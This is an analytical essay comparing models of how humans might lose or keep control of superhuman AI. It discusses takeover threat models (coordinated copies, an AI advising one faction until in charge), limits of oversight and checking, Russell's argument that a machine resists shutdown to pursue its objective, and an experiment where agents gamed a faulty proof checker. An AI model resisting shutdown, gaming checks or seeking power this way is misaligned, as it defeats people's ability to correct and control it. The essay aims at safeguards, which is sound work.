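People control an AI system if they can decide what it does, correct its mistakes and switch it off, even when its own goals would lead it to resist. Advocates of the chimpanzee comparison expect us to lose this control because we would no longer understand what was happening to us. We could also lose control to machines that were only faster or more numerous than we are, but we would understand how it was happening. That understanding would give us more ways to protect ourselves, such as setting rules, finding allies and checking the machines' work.

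### Losing without understanding why

If the chimpanzee comparison is right, being more vigilant would not help us much, because we wouldn't know what to watch for. We would be in the position of gorillas living on land that a mining company wants. A gorilla may chase away a man with a saw, but it doesn't know about the company, the bank that lends the company money or the officials who grant the permit. Gorillas can't bargain with any of them because they don't know there is anything to bargain about.

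The comparison rests on a single case, and other pairs of species don't fit it. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the example of chimpanzees and leopards, which live alongside each other. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer, but they don't control leopards' numbers or territory, and leopards quite often kill them. The author knows of no general pattern in which cleverer animals dominate less clever ones.

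The usual reply is that intelligence decides the outcome only when the gap is large. A reader of the online magazine The Argument argues that someone with an IQ of 130 may not plan better than someone with an IQ of 120, but will almost certainly plan better than someone with an IQ of 80. On this view, the gap between chimpanzees and leopards is too small to matter.

The reply is plausible, but nobody has a unit for measuring such gaps. If we call a gap large because one side dominates the other, the reply is true by definition. Some commenters on the leopard post suggest specific abilities that make a gap decisive, such as making weapons better than other animals' teeth and claws, or accumulating knowledge over generations. These abilities explain why humans dominate leopards while chimpanzees don't. But humans already have both, so a superintelligence would face an opponent with weapons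 and science, which our ancestors never did.

Another reader of The Argument doubts that even a huge gap in intelligence guarantees that the smarter side gets what it wants. People would love to be rid of *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that spreads malaria, but they are nowhere near exterminating it. This is a good counterexample, but mosquitoes have no say in what people do, so if we survived superintelligence only as they have survived us, we would have lost control.

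The weaker side can sometimes win by limiting its own choices. In the game of Chicken, which another commenter on the leopard post discusses, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel will beat any opponent who would rather lose than crash, however clever that opponent is. People might similarly commit to shutting down whole data centres if an AI did certain things. The threat would work only while the AI needed those data centres and couldn't undo the commitment. Gorillas can't make such a threat to a mining company, which is an important difference between their position and ours.

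### Gorillas did not train humans

Gorillas had no part in designing humans, but AI developers choose what a system learns from, reward the behaviour they want, test each version and discard the ones they dislike. They also own the computers it runs on. The gorilla problem may describe life after a loss of control, but we can't use it to estimate how likely that loss is, because gorillas never had control over humans.

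The main reply is that training a system does not guarantee it will have the goals its developers intended. In what Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. He argues that we can't specify such an objective completely and correctly. His example is social-media software that was given the objective of getting more clicks and learned to do so by manipulating what users wanted.

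A machine with the wrong objective would also have a reason to resist correction. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless we build one in. Russell replies that they don't need an instinct, because a machine that has been switched off can't achieve the objective we gave it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert society to achieve a goal without understanding the problems this caused people. Russell replies that the program might understand those problems but would have no reason to avoid them if its goal left them out.

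Language models learn from human writing and from people's judgements of their answers, so they pick up many values that nobody has written down. This weakens Russell's 2019 point about specifying everything in advance. But a system that cares about people and one that behaves well only to earn rewards could still act identically in every test.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who had more surviving children but produced people who use contraception. Developers have a big advantage over natural selection, because they can examine a system part-way through training and change how they train it. That advantage is probably greatest while the system is no cleverer than the people testing it. Anyone who expects a gap in intelligence like the one between species should therefore want developers to get the system's goals right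 before the gap opens.

### Outnumbered by minds no better than ours

Humans could also lose control of AIs whose intelligence is no better in quality than their own. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. He addressed whether AIs could overpower us and set aside whether they would want to.

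Karnofsky's calculation starts from Cotra's estimates of computing power. Training a human-level AI takes far more computing than running it, so once training ends, its developer could use the same computers to run many copies. Assuming that the first such system arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person working remotely can do, he estimates that the computing used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

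The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, which might bring their number into the billions. Karnofsky asks us to imagine a similar number of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. We would worry about them even though they had no bodies on Earth.

The argument depends on the copies acting together. Karnofsky states this as a premise, and *Some thoughts on AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* objects that the argument assumes the AIs can coordinate fluidly across their whole population. Without coordination, a large population can achieve much less. Small governments have ruled large, unhappy populations for centuries because organising a revolt is hard and dangerous.

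Coordination would probably be easier for copies of one AI. Genewein and colleagues describe copies of a single agent as the extreme case of a group with the same goals, and expect such groups to communicate at very high bandwidth. But because the copies share the same training, nearly all of them should be trustworthy if it goes well, and perhaps none will be if it goes badly. A country of 300 million people doesn't face quite the same risk, because its citizens don't all have the same upbringing.

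*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* argues that Karnofsky leaves out geopolitics. Rival governments would be watching one another's AI systems, and some would have systems of their own. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among companies or countries wouldn't protect us if the AIs on every side preferred to cooperate with each other. That is true, but AIs from rival developers would need some reason to prefer each other to the people they worked for.

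Control also depends on how long AI stays near the human level. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay arguing that we should expect catastrophe from superintelligence, argues that several years of human-level AI would change the world before any much stronger system arrived, giving defenders millions of capable assistants. A forecaster who expects a slow takeoff therefore has a reason to be more hopeful about control, if the AIs that arrive first are trustworthy enough to help. *The Problem* describes a long stay at the level of the best human scientists as unlikely, and predicts that strong AIs will fall well outside the human range.

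A simpler problem with speed is that people can't read the output fast enough. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents wrote nearly 100 billion words in less than four days. One person reading 250 words a minute for forty hours a week would need about 3,000 years to read them all. Supervisors would have to rely on samples, summaries or other machines.

They could also make the machine wait. Extra time helped people a lot when they played against the Leela chess program, and requiring a week of human review before certain actions would similarly give supervisors time to think. But to an AI working at ten times human speed, a week is like ten weeks, so any company that ignored the rule would gain a large advantage over its competitors.

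### How a few hundred Spaniards defeated empires

Many people assume that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputed this in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), using three conquests from the early sixteenth century:

| Commander | Starting force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
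| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men in 1519 | Took the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000–200,000 local allies |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers in 1532 | Captured the Inca emperor during a civil war; Spanish rule was secure by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Took ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, sometimes against enemies with more cannons |

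Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish and Portuguese invaders had better weapons, but not overwhelmingly better ones. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest of the invaders' success to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. The invaders had already overrun other places, whereas the people they attacked had never faced such an invasion. He infers that an AI only somewhat better than its opponents might take over, perhaps by advising one group of humans in a conflict with another until the AI was in charge.

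In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey you. Each victory brings allies for the next one. A force of 500 that tripled with every victory would number about 120,000 after five, which helps explain how a small initial advantage could have such a large effect.

Historians give the allies much more of the credit. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without local help, above all from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. According to Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, fewer than 1% of the attackers in the final siege were Spaniards, the victory left Mexico far from Spanish control, and wars in the region went on for another 26 years. In *Seven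 Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall also rejects the idea that a few Spaniards quickly brought down great empires.

Disease also weakened the defenders. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with a Spanish expedition sent to replace Cortés, and took five months to spread to the capital, where it killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* estimates that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million of about 25 million people within six months, and notes that it reached the Incas before the Spanish did. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) gives the same range of deaths.

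Kokotajlo replies that smallpox killed Cortés's allies too, and that no epidemic helped Afonso. But Afonso achieved less, since he took ports rather than empires. A New York Journal of Books review of J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* explains that Europeans in Asia often deferred to powerful states, and that they came to dominate the sea largely because those states had little interest in fighting or trading there.

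The conquests are still good counterexamples to the claim that a takeover must start with overwhelming power. But they are a biased sample of precedents for AI, because Kokotajlo chose famous successes. He accepts that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other parties wandered the Americas and starved. The conquistadors could also find food and shelter where they went, while an AI depends on computers and electricity that people supply.

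The danger of a divided opposition probably carries over best to AI. Carballo explains that Mexican empires usually collected taxes from their subjects but let them run their own affairs. The Tlaxcaltecs could therefore expect an alliance with the newcomers to leave them largely independent, but Spain was starting to impose much more direct rule. Governments might make a similar mistake if they used powerful AI against their rivals and assumed it would stay as manageable as earlier technologies. This would be an ordinary misjudgement of a contest they could understand, so the danger doesn't require a gap in intelligence like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

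### Babies, shareholders and voters

Less capable people sometimes direct more capable ones. At a conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, pointed to an extreme case, a mother controlled by her baby, which he called the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would want to protect us even after it became much cleverer than us.

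The baby can influence its mother because she has inherited a tendency to care for it. Mothers who ignored crying babies left fewer descendants, so evolution made crying very hard to ignore. AI systems have no such history, and customers and developers select them for usefulness. Developers who try to train a system to care again face the problem of knowing whether the training has worked. Hinton accepted that it was unclear how anyone could instill this care.

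A baby also has much less control than Hinton's description suggests. Its crying can get it fed, but its mother will still have it vaccinated while it screams. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection is reasonable, since most adults would want more than good care. But for anyone who accepts the chimpanzee comparison, the baby is the most relevant of these cases, because only it has a comparable gap in understanding.

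Shareholders have far more formal control over the managers they employ. Most shareholders in an airline couldn't run it, but together they can dismiss the person who does. The law requires managers to act in the company's interests and publish accounts, auditors examine those accounts, and other executives are willing to replace the managers. The system fails when the experts who are supposed to check on managers depend on those managers. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it.

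Voters know much less than officials about most policies. They rely on opposition parties, journalists and courts, which have their own experts and often have reasons to expose mistakes. An official who ignores an election result also needs police officers, soldiers and civil servants to cooperate.

Some of this could work for AI. Fines and prison wouldn't deter a machine, but they can still deter the company that runs it. AI systems could act as the rival experts, with one developer's model checking another's. This gives more protection if the models make different mistakes. If ten checkers each have an even chance of noticing a hidden flaw, and their failures are independent, all ten will miss it only about once in a thousand times. If they share a blind spot that covers 10% of flaws, they will all miss about 10%, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot won't help. Copies of one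 model, or models trained on much the same data, may well share blind spots.

Replacing officials' subordinates with AIs would also remove a safeguard. Today, a ruler who gives an illegal order has to find people willing to carry it out. If machines did the work of soldiers and clerks, whoever controlled the machines would no longer need those people's consent.

The arrangements for managers and officials also depend on the two sides having similar minds. A shareholder could learn accounting, and a voter can usually follow an argument between two economists. Given enough time, we should still be able to follow the reasoning of a superintelligence that was only faster or more numerous than us. If its thinking were of much higher quality than ours, we might be unable to follow an argument between rival AIs and could judge them only by whether their predictions came true.

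### Checking answers we could not have found

People can sometimes control a system that is more capable than they are, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone working by hand to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 might have to divide it by as many as 24 prime numbers. Checking that the answer is 89 and 97 takes one multiplication.

Proofs written in Lean extend this idea to nearly all of mathematics. Software can check each step without any explanation of why the author chose it, so a simple program can check the work of a brilliant mind. That is how experts could confirm the Riemann proof before they understood it.

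People still have to trust the checking program. They must also check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about, since a correct proof of a slightly different statement would be useless. But a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and specialists can examine it line by line.

This method could work even across a gap in quality, so it is especially valuable to anyone who accepts the chimpanzee comparison. Software engineers can already use it to prove, for example, that a program will never read memory it shouldn't. If a superintelligence supplied both a program and such a proof, we could rely on that property without understanding the rest of the superintelligence's reasoning.

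### When there is no reliable check

Most decisions can't be checked with a proof. Nobody can prove that an economic policy will be good for people or that a new drug will have no harmful effects after twenty years. A gorilla can tell whether its keeper has brought fruit, but not whether the reserve will still exist in ten years. Similarly, we could judge an AI's immediate results and still miss the consequences that mattered most.

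Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty of testing such systems the "evaluation problem". Developers need tests that give frequent, detailed feedback on general ability, work above the human level, and keep systems safe as they improve. People can't judge a superhuman answer just by comparing it with their own, or review millions of answers by hand. Automatic tests are fast enough, but they only cover behaviour their designers have more or less anticipated. Groups of agents under pressure to reach a goal have already found ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted.

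Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. The automatic proof checker had a fault that let an agent replace a problem with a trivial one. One agent discovered this when the problems became difficult, and the trick soon spread. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The experimenters think the objectors could have contained it if they had been able to punish cheats or call in a human.

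The timing of the discovery was probably no accident, because a small fault in a test does the most damage on the hardest problems. Suppose that each attempt has a probability *g* of being a good answer and a probability *b* of being a bad answer that passes anyway. If an AI keeps trying until something passes, the share of accepted answers that are bad is *b*/(*b* + *g*). With *b* at one in a thousand, the results are:

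| | Chance that an attempt is good | Share of accepted answers that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 1 in 2 | 0.2% |
| Hard problem | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| Very hard problem | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

A test that has worked well for years on easier problems could fail on very hard ones, where people will most want a superintelligence's help. A correct proof checker avoids this because its *b* is zero.

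Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to get better tests. One is to have AIs write new tests automatically, for instance by competing to set problems for each other. The other is to judge systems by open-ended goals such as general scientific progress, which are harder to fake but give slow and noisy feedback. They say keeping systems safe remains an open problem under either approach.

The models therefore favour different safeguards, though several could be useful whichever model is right:

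| Model | Main danger | Safeguard it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee comparison | We can't follow what the system is doing or judge its explanations | Getting its goals right before the gap opens, and relying on it mainly where exact checks exist |
| Speed superintelligence | It acts before people can review its work | Compulsory delays before irreversible actions, with automatic checks for everything else |
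| Collective superintelligence | Huge numbers of copies act together, or all share one fault | Independent AI systems that check one another, and human control of computers and weapons |
| Somewhat better minds in a divided world | Rival groups of people help an AI gain power | Agreements between governments, and outside inspection of the most powerful systems |
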